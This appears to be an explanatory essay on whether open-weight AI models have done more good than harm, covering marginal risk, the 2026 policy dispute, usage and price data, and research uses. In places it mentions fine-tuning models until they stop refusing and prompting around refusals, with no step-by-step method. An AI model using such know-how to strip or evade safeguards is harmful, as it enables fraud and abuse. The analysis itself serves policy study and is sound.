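# Have unrestricted open-weight AI models done more good than harm? The evidence, and the harms that are hard to measure

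## Open-weight models, unrestricted use and the meaning of "net positive"

Open-weight AI models are models that anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are available only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Companies in the United States, China, France and elsewhere have released many open-weight models since 2023, and people still disagree about whether this does more good than harm. Supporters say that open models make software cheaper, allow independent research and leave less power in the hands of a few firms. Critics say that people use them for fraud, cyberattacks and making sexual images of real people without their consent, and that they could help someone develop biological weapons. Some critics add that open releases push the whole field to move faster than is safe.

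A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 series at 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. The leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads finished weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

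People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James divides a model into weights, code and training data. An open-weight release only has to include the weights. Open-source AI also comes with the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. Meta's Llama models don't meet that standard, because their licences are restrictive and they come without training code. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, does meet it, and researchers have used its data to insert new facts during training and watch the model memorise or forget them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the availability of the weights as the deciding factor, whatever else a developer publishes. That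 makes sense for a question about harm, because a fraudster needs only the weights, though a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source also needs the data.

### What a developer gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses three kinds of control, the first of which is over what the model refuses to do. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A closed model runs on the company's own servers, often with filters on its inputs and outputs, but anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. Closed models are also vulnerable, though less so, because some companies let customers fine-tune them through a service. Developers of open models have begun to look for protection that survives tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can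 prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.

The original developer of an open-weight model also can't monitor its use by default. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people run these models on their own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or through companies that specialise in hosting models. A specialised host knows which model its customers are using and could agree to watch for abuse, but nobody is in that position when the model runs on a laptop.

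Third, the developer loses the power to withdraw the model. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have. A closed provider that discovers a dangerous flaw can patch it for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a fix and hope people install it.

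"Open-weight" therefore describes how a developer publishes a model, and "unrestricted" describes how somebody runs it. A model is unrestricted when it runs outside any provider's monitoring and has no working refusals. A fraudster who strips out a model's refusals and runs it at home is using an unrestricted model. A hospital that runs the same model on its own server with the refusals intact is not, nor is a customer of a hosting company that filters requests. Developers can't publish weights for the hospital and withhold them from the fraudster, so an assessment of open release should count the harm the fraudster does, however ordinary the other uses are. Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

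### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but by March copies were circulating on the open internet. Kapoor and colleagues say this shows that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, its first since 2019. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

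Chinese developers then released three notable models in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and made its weights available on the 27th. K3 ranked above most of the models Anthropic and OpenAI were selling, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A shorter lag behind closed models increases both the potential benefits and the potential harms, since a stronger open model is more useful to small businesses and also to criminals.

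### Net positive compared with what?

To call open-weight models "net positive" is to claim that their benefits exceed their harms. Each side of that sum has to be a difference from some other state of affairs, because people had software before these models and criminals had tools. Written out:

net benefit = (benefits with the release − benefits without it) − (harms with the release − harms without it)

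The phrase "without it" is hard to interpret because there are at least three reasonable counterfactuals, or accounts of what would have happened instead.

- **No open-weight models at all.** Everyone makes do with closed services, older software or nothing. This is the natural comparison for a judgement on the whole practice since 2023.
- **The same models, offered only as a service.** The abilities exist, and the developer keeps its refusals, monitoring and off-switch. A regulator deciding whether to permit the release of weights would want this one.
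- **One developer holds back while others release.** This is the situation of a single company, or a single country, that doubts whether its own restraint would change anything.

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a company releases a model with open weights, and over the next year its users gain $100 million in value while fraudsters who use it cost their victims $40 million. Nobody disputes either figure. If there had been no open models, the same users would have got $50 million of value from other tools, and the same fraudsters would have done $10 million of damage. If the company had offered the model only as a service, it would have satisfied all but the few users who cannot send their data to an outside firm, and account bans would have stopped much of the fraud. If this company alone had held back its model, almost everyone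 would have used a rival's slightly weaker open model instead.

| Compared with | Benefits without the release | Harms without the release | Added benefit | Added harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight models | $50m | $10m | $50m | $30m | +$20m |
| The same model as a service | $85m | $15m | $15m | $25m | −$10m |
| Only this developer holds back | $95m | $38m | $5m | $2m | +$3m |

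The release is a clear gain, a loss or nearly irrelevant depending on the row, though the facts about the model are the same in each. Mixing the rows distorts the result even more. An enthusiast who takes the added benefit from the first row and the added harm from the last gets +$48 million, while a critic who does the reverse gets −$25 million. People arguing about open models make this mistake often enough that it is worth checking whether they have measured the benefits against a world with no open models and the harms against a world where somebody else would have released one anyway.

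The last row also favors the releasing company, because it assumes that bad actors would switch easily to the rival's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in a related setting, where AI companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has already done so. They argue that misuse stays level only if criminals know the competitor's riskier model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Accidental harm can increase even if misuse doesn't. If one model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second model that does the same reaches more people and does more harm.

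### Marginal risk

The "added harm" column covers what this debate calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, earlier open models and other tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues built a method around it because they thought researchers were talking past one another. Their plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), uses a 2023 MIT study as a cautionary example. The MIT researchers looked at what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens, and urged policymakers to stop such weights from spreading, but they had not compared the models' answers with what the internet offers. When the RAND research institute and OpenAI made that comparison with the models of that time, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people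 with the internet alone.

The method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already existed, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then assesses the marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add despite those defences, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

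Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. The first was sexual images of real people made without consent, which were already a serious problem before open image models. People had used Photoshop to make them for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open models made the problem worse because users could tune them to depict a particular person and then share the tuned model with people who had no technical skill. Defence looked hard, since the models run on a phone or a laptop and the ones already released will stay in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They judged it low in the second case, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same ones, and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with open models. They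 stated that this judgement assumed the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since February 2024, so the judgement is best read as applying to that time.

They also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but on its own it does not show that open models add to it. The method assesses only the risk side of net benefit. They acknowledge that it cannot weigh risk against benefit, does not account for what society loses when a developer does not release a model, and cannot identify dangers that nobody has thought of.

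*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm a model will do later. Using DeepSeek R1 as an example, it says that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around the model's refusals with prompts, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals further.

A more damaging objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that each new open model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the one before. Each increase looks small, but after ten of them the risk is 63% higher. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, or risk creep. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why it is worse for open models than for closed ones. A company can roll back a closed model, which can lower the general level of risk, but it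 can't withdraw an open one, so every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next. A developer can also meet any limit on the increase per release by making smaller releases more often, so that the total risk rises just as fast, as *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

A commenter on that post gives a deliberately extreme example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers. The third developer adds less than three percentage points of risk, though the total risk is appalling with or without it.

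Defenders of marginal risk reply that a fixed baseline also has failings. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer that always measured risk against 2023 conditions could fall behind less careful rivals. It would also be ignoring real changes in threats, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A rule that ignored what is already available could impose heavy burdens to prevent something that anyone can do with a model released for download last year. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts this argument, but adds that marginal risk must be compared with a set standard of tolerable risk.

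With that condition the reply works, though it concedes most of the objection. A comparison with current alternatives can inform a decision about one release, but judging whether a long run of releases has gone well requires a running total from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* follows this logic in recommending that developers say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, and that they prepare to bring the total risk down before it becomes unacceptable. Whether open-weight models have done more good than harm so far is a question about the total, so the first counterfactual, a world without any of them, fits it best, even though it is the hardest of the three to reconstruct.

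### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight in Washington. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. US officials were also reportedly considering banning American firms from using Chinese ones. On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories, according to 吕's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

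The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They accept that the models carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control weights once they are released and altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and because relying on a few closed models would create a few points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. They ask the government to widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and want the law to deal separately with its unlawful uses.

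Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive responded on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is misuse and faulty alignment, where he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because nobody can monitor or recall them. He argues that a ban applied to American businesses would not help because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead asks for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and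 closed. Amodei adds that the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

The two documents agree on more than the headlines suggested. Amodei shares the signatories' views on access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagrees with them about whether openness favours the defence. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other countermeasures take years to make and distribute. Neither side offers measurements, and they disagree about what to do without them. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Irreversibility supports his position, because no one can take back an open model once it has demonstrated a serious harm. The signatories can answer that a mandatory test is also a barrier to entry,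 and that its cost depends entirely on where the government sets the line for "sufficiently capable".

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and the investors who signed the letter fund start-ups that could never afford to train a large model themselves, as 吕 observed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing a share offering whose price depended on customers continuing to pay for them, though Amodei denies that he ever aimed to protect the business. OpenAI also sold mostly closed models and was preparing a share offering, but it signed the letter.

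## Records of use and prices: what users have gained

The claim that open-weight models save people money is easier to check than most claims in the July 2026 dispute, because people leave records when they download a model, pay a company to run it or answer a survey about it. These records consistently show that use has grown fast since 2025. It is harder to establish how much better off this has made anyone. The best-known estimate, about $25 billion a year, is of money that customers could have saved but didn't.

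### Downloads, traffic and surveys

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million models by November 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 that generate text. Five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models in July 2025 were general-purpose models less than a year old, so people evidently take up new releases quickly. *Chinese Models Flip Open-Source Leadership*, a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's own figures, reports that models from Chinese developers accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and models from American developers for 36.5%.

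Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same file hundreds of times, a hobbyist may download a model and never use it, and a hosting company may download a model once and then serve it to a million customers.

Marketplaces come closer to measuring use, because they count tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The largest, OpenRouter, lets developers reach hundreds of open and closed models through one account. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models accounted for 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but only 4% of the revenue. A year later, in August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that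 the marketplace handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, 111 trillion of them through Chinese models, though a Chinese model doesn't necessarily have open weights.

The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, where the shift was even faster. The figures for April to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The share for the previous December comes from Gillin, and the share for August comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

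| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| December 2025 | AI Gateway | 7% | – |
| April 2026 | AI Gateway | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | AI Gateway | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | AI Gateway | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | AI Gateway | 56% | – |

Vercel's "open-weight" category covers only four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, serving their own models. Their rising share shows that customers like the models and the prices, but not necessarily that customers gain from the weights being open. If the companies had offered the same models only as a service, without publishing the weights, they would probably still have had much of this traffic.

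Open models' measured share of use also depends heavily on whether tokens or customers are counted. In June 2026, when open models had 29% of AI Gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). As Business Standard (2026) pointed out, open models are used disproportionately for tasks that consume many tokens, such as coding and running autonomous agents, while closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, so open models' share of tokens can jump without many more people using them.

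Both marketplaces are also small. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market they studied. In November 2026, the hosting company Fireworks said it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models, compared with about 30 trillion for all of OpenRouter. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) collected these disclosures and called every measurement of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Nobody counts the tokens that a model processes on a laptop or a hospital's own server.

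Surveys record some of that private use. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But "used" can include brief experiments, and only 51% of the developers using open models ran them in a finished product, against 63% for closed models. Mozilla, which ran the survey with SlashData, also broke down the difficulties developers named: 27% cited the cost of computing, 26% cited security, privacy or compliance, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. An earlier business survey, McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, found that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source AI model. Neither survey shows how much the models were used.

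### What people use them for, and at what price

Much of the work is routine. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes businesses using cheap models for simple coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keeping expensive ones for hard problems. Vercel's figures fit that account. In July 2026, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in coding, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the money. Entertainment is a large part of the rest. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens with OpenRouter, in which it had invested. Its summary, *State of AI*, describes role-play as "dominant across models".

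Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. One developer quoted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. But the discount is smaller for the strongest open models. Mozilla put the best one at 60% of the closed leader's price in September 2026, and Vercel's customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek. DeepSeek raised its own output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August.

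The average price of a token on AI Gateway fell by 13.6% in July and, Kitson reports, by another 23.2% in August. Vercel traced all of July's fall to customers changing models. If they had kept June's mix, they would have paid about the same as before. Some of them saved money by moving to GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest closed model, rather than to an open one.

### Nagle and Yue's estimate

Nagle and Yue studied why customers kept paying for closed models when open ones seemed to be better value. They matched daily usage and prices for the models on OpenRouter with scores on standard tests. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in the summer of 2025 and open models $0.23, or 87% less. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, open models reached 90% of the closed models' score. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match a new closed-model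 record on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

Competition between hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Publishing a model's weights gives users the benefit of this competition, which they could not get from a model available only from its developer.

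Nagle and Yue then simulated what would happen if customers switched. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less, and moved all of the closed model's traffic to it. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. About 79% of closed-model tokens had such an alternative. Across four tests and three rules for choosing the replacement, savings ranged from 57.4% to 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%.

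To extend this beyond OpenRouter, they needed the size of the whole market for language models sold through programming interfaces. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated it at $3.5 billion for 2024 and $8.4 billion for the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue fitted an exponential curve to those two figures, which gave $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the year. The central calculation is then one line:

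$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

The $24.8 billion saving depends heavily on the curve used to estimate the size of the market. The paper's appendix also fits a straight line, which puts the 2025 market at $21.2 billion, and a power curve, which puts it at $24.9 billion. At the same 70.6% savings rate, the saving would be $15.0 billion or $17.6 billion. Sizing the market from Google's token counts or OpenAI's revenue gives larger savings, up to $48.3 billion at the highest savings rate. The paper describes its market sizes as order-of-magnitude estimates, so the $24.8 billion deserves the same caution.

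The $24.8 billion estimate also counts savings that customers could have made but didn't, so it doesn't measure the good done so far. To estimate the savings they did make, Nagle and Yue calculated what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. This is the estimate to use for comparison with a world without open models, and it is between one-seventieth and one-twentieth of the $24.8 billion. It is low partly because open models had a small share in 2025, and partly because closed companies sell cheap models too, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Because of those cheap closed models, customers could also have saved some of the $24.8 billion just by moving to a newer closed model. The data end in September 2025, before most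 of the growth on the marketplaces, so the realised savings for 2026 are probably larger.

Whether users could have saved the estimated $25 billion depends on why they stayed with closed models. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones. They suggest some good reasons for this, such as the cost of rebuilding software around a new model, the legal recourse that comes with an established supplier, and qualities that the tests miss. They also suggest bad ones, including the belief that running an open model exposes a company's data. They can't tell from their figures how much of the gap each kind of reason explains. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, notes that the $25 billion leaves out switching costs, and quotes Nagle as saying that switching will be costly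 "in the short run". Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Customers can also save money without society becoming richer. If a company saves a dollar that would have been profit for the seller of a closed model, the seller loses that dollar and may have less to spend on frontier research. Society gains only if the work takes fewer resources, or if people do useful work that they would otherwise have skipped.

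### If closed providers had cut their prices anyway

Nagle and Yue's simulation holds the prices of closed models fixed. Averaged over all its versions, it lowers the price of a million tokens from $1.72 to $0.50. But closed models' prices could have fallen for reasons unrelated to open models, such as cheaper chips or competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To allow for this, the table applies a range of cuts to the $1.72 price and keeps usage and the $0.50 price fixed.

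| Cut in closed prices | Closed price per million tokens | Saved by switching | Saving across the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.72 | $1.22 | $24.9bn |
| 25% | $1.29 | $0.79 | $16.1bn |
| 50% | $0.86 | $0.36 | $7.3bn |
| 71% | $0.50 | nothing | nothing |

The first row differs slightly from $24.8 billion because it uses average prices instead of the median saving. Halving the prices of closed models removes about 70% of the gain from switching.

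If open models caused the same price cut, however, customers who never used one would also have benefited, and that benefit would not be recorded in usage data. This effect could easily be larger than the savings Nagle and Yue measured. Closed models took about 96% of revenue, or roughly $33.6 billion of the $35.1 billion market they studied. If closed models' prices would have been 10% higher without open models, their customers would have paid an extra $3.4 billion for the same use, nearly three times the top of the range for realised savings.

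Some evidence suggests that open releases hold prices down. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who stayed with other suppliers. This is ordinary bargaining, since a customer with a credible cheap alternative can demand a better price without switching. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) claims that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors.

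The records from OpenRouter and Vercel don't show this so clearly. Nagle and Yue found that prices within a model family stayed fairly stable over their study period, and Vercel's July 2026 prices were flat once the mix of models was held constant. Closed companies may respond by launching cheaper models instead of cutting the prices of old ones, which would reconcile the two findings, but competition from other closed companies would give them the same incentive. Over the longer run, Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's standard fell about 60-fold in 45 months, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 600-fold decline in prices. Neither figure isolates the effect of open models, because better chips and more efficient software were pushing prices down throughout.

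Spending comparisons also miss benefits that never had a price. Nagle and Yue leave out models that people run privately, models that customers have fine-tuned, and the knowledge that other developers gain from a release. They cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that AI chatbots gave consumers $97 billion of value beyond what they paid, which a comparison of bills does not count. There is also no earlier bill to compare when a business does something for the first time because a model made it affordable. Vercel found that most of Kimi K3's early traffic was new demand and had not come from other Kimi models.

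*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that direct studies of open-weight models are scarce and tries to fill the gap by analogy. It cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national output worldwide. The analogy is weak for money saved, because a copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing to run, while a large model needs expensive chips for every answer.

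### Why people run the models themselves

Cost is only one motive, and it may not be the main one for people who run models at home. Lee, Howison and colleagues (*Open AI in the Wild*, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts.

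Members repeatedly cited control as a reason for running models locally. One complained that a company had changed its model without notice and broken their work, which can't happen with a model stored on one's own computer. Privacy was another reason. One member needed to run a model locally to use it in therapy without sending patients' information to an outside company. Others wanted to experiment without tracking usage charges. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

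That sum excludes the price of the computer. Another member calculated that an Apple machine would have to run at full capacity for six years to recoup its price compared with using OpenAI's models. Members also complained about difficult installation and weaker general ability. They seem to accept much inconvenience in return for control, and sometimes save money too. Mozilla's developer survey found similar motives, with cost and privacy the top reasons for choosing a model.

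Lee and colleagues can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. They studied enthusiasts who chose to join a forum about local models, and the posts end in the month DeepSeek released R1. People who use a model for fraud also have little reason to say so there.

### What lawful users gain from a model that doesn't refuse

Some members of the forum wanted models without refusals, and compared the safety filters on closed models to a blunt knife. The uses Lee and colleagues report are horror fiction and erotic role-play, and members defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography. Role-play is prominent in OpenRouter's traffic, which suggests considerable demand for such uses, although most role-play doesn't require an unrestricted model and it isn't clear from the published summary how much of it is sexual.

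Other cases are more serious. A security tester who wants working attack code to try on a client's network sends the same request as someone planning to break into that network. A nurse may ask which dose of a drug is lethal, and a teenager may ask a frank question about sex. A developer that can't tell these people from dangerous or vulnerable ones has to refuse some of them, and each wrongful refusal does some harm. The total harm depends on how often current closed models refuse such requests, and on whether a closed provider could serve professionals by checking who they are. Neither the forum study nor the traffic data measures this.

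The therapist who handles sensitive data could use a model with its refusals intact, as could a hospital that runs a model on its own server. Nearly all the uses in the price records don't need refusals removed either. A company that summarises invoices with DeepSeek, for example, gains nothing from a model that can answer questions about explosives. So the benefits with the best evidence come from open weights in general, and the only evidence for benefits that specifically need a model without refusals is a few anecdotes. Even a complete count of models with refusals removed would not show what share of their users are novelists.

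### Smaller languages and poorer countries

Open models ought to be especially valuable where no company sees a market. Mozilla's report opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on the phone, in places with no signal to reach a model in a data centre.

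These are good examples, but they don't include user numbers or any measure of what people gained. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that countries with little computing power can adapt existing open models instead of training their own, but that a shortage of computing power still limits who can take part. Language can also be an obstacle. Members of r/LocalLLaMA said that closed models handled a wider range of languages better, at least up to January 2025.

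The surveys provide the least evidence about poorer regions, where the argument for open models is strongest. SlashData found the highest use of open models in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% each, and these regions include some of the world's richest and most technically advanced economies. Mozilla's regional table of the difficulties developers face has columns for South Asia and South America, but none for Africa.

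## Research records: what open weights have done for science and security

Researchers leave better records than most users of open models because they publish what they did and usually name the model they used. Their papers help establish whether people needed the weights or could have used a closed model's service instead, which prices and downloads can't settle.

### Which studies need the weights

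Much AI research consists of prompting, which means sending a model questions and studying its answers. This way, researchers can measure the mathematical skill, biases or tendency to make things up of any model they can query. Closed models often suit this work better because they tend to be stronger and have a convenient interface.

Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate values, which interpretability researchers use to try to work out how it arrives at an answer. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for CSET, describes a team in Singapore that found several layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safety and edited them, making the models harder to trick into breaking their rules. OpenAI's customers couldn't have tried this on a closed model, because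 the company's fine-tuning service showed them a few summary measures of how training was going but none of the model's internals.

Only some experiments that retrain a model require access to its weights. One team used OpenAI's service to show that a handful of hostile examples could weaken GPT-3.5's refusals, and that some 50,000 harmless ones could too. But in June 2025 the service accepted only 512 megabytes of data unless a customer asked for more, and it offered only three training methods with a few settings, so researchers couldn't use it to test a new method. OpenAI had also halved the data limit while Miller and colleagues were doing their study, and changes like that make it harder to plan a long project around the service.

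Open weights also let other scientists repeat a result on exactly the same model, even after a closed developer would have updated or retired it. When researchers tested ChatGPT's mathematics through its website, OpenAI gave no official information about which version they were using. Weights alone are not enough to repeat a model's training, which also takes the data and the code, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers a checklist for deciding when a closed model is good enough, and says researchers often leave that choice unexamined.

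### Counting the papers

Miller and colleagues picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed about 550 of the most-cited papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They found 258 that had used the models in ways that required the weights. The table gives the share of those 258 papers that used the models in each way. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used the models in more than one way.

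| Use | Share of papers | Could a closed model's customers do it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Barely |
| Compressing the model to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued training on large general datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing how models run on different hardware | 1% | No |

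For comparison, they found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which relied on prompting. They had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

This is good evidence that researchers do things with open weights that they can't do with closed services. It doesn't show how much research depends on open weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. Papers that name a model in the title are also more likely to be about the model itself than to be, for example, medical studies that used one to sort records.

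In *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) gathered 268,694 papers that cited any of 1,942 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can adapt. They used software to separate real use from passing mentions. Since 2019, 92% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights.

Most of the models were nothing like Kimi K3, so this is weaker evidence for openness than it appears. Image models made up 65% of all use, and the most used model in chemistry was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, or individual weights. Hardly anyone in Washington wants to restrict ten-year-old image-recognition models. Use of closed models also grew far faster from 2020 to 2023, by 336% a year against 20% for open ones, though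 from a very low base.

The newest count, Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers only language models. It searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself, not just to help write it up. About 72% of such papers from the first half of 2026 used at least one open-weight model family. Most papers from that period compared several families, and 87% of those comparisons included an open one. Papers that relied on a single family better show what researchers choose when they have to pick, and 44% of those used an open one.

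Even the choice of an open model may have little to do with its weights being available. Among papers that used a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open models, while use of Meta's Llama and France's Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open model, after adjusting for date and field. Dunivin concludes that scientists are partly following the models and markets around them, rather than turning towards open science in general. The count also doesn't distinguish papers that only prompted Qwen through a website from those that studied its internals.

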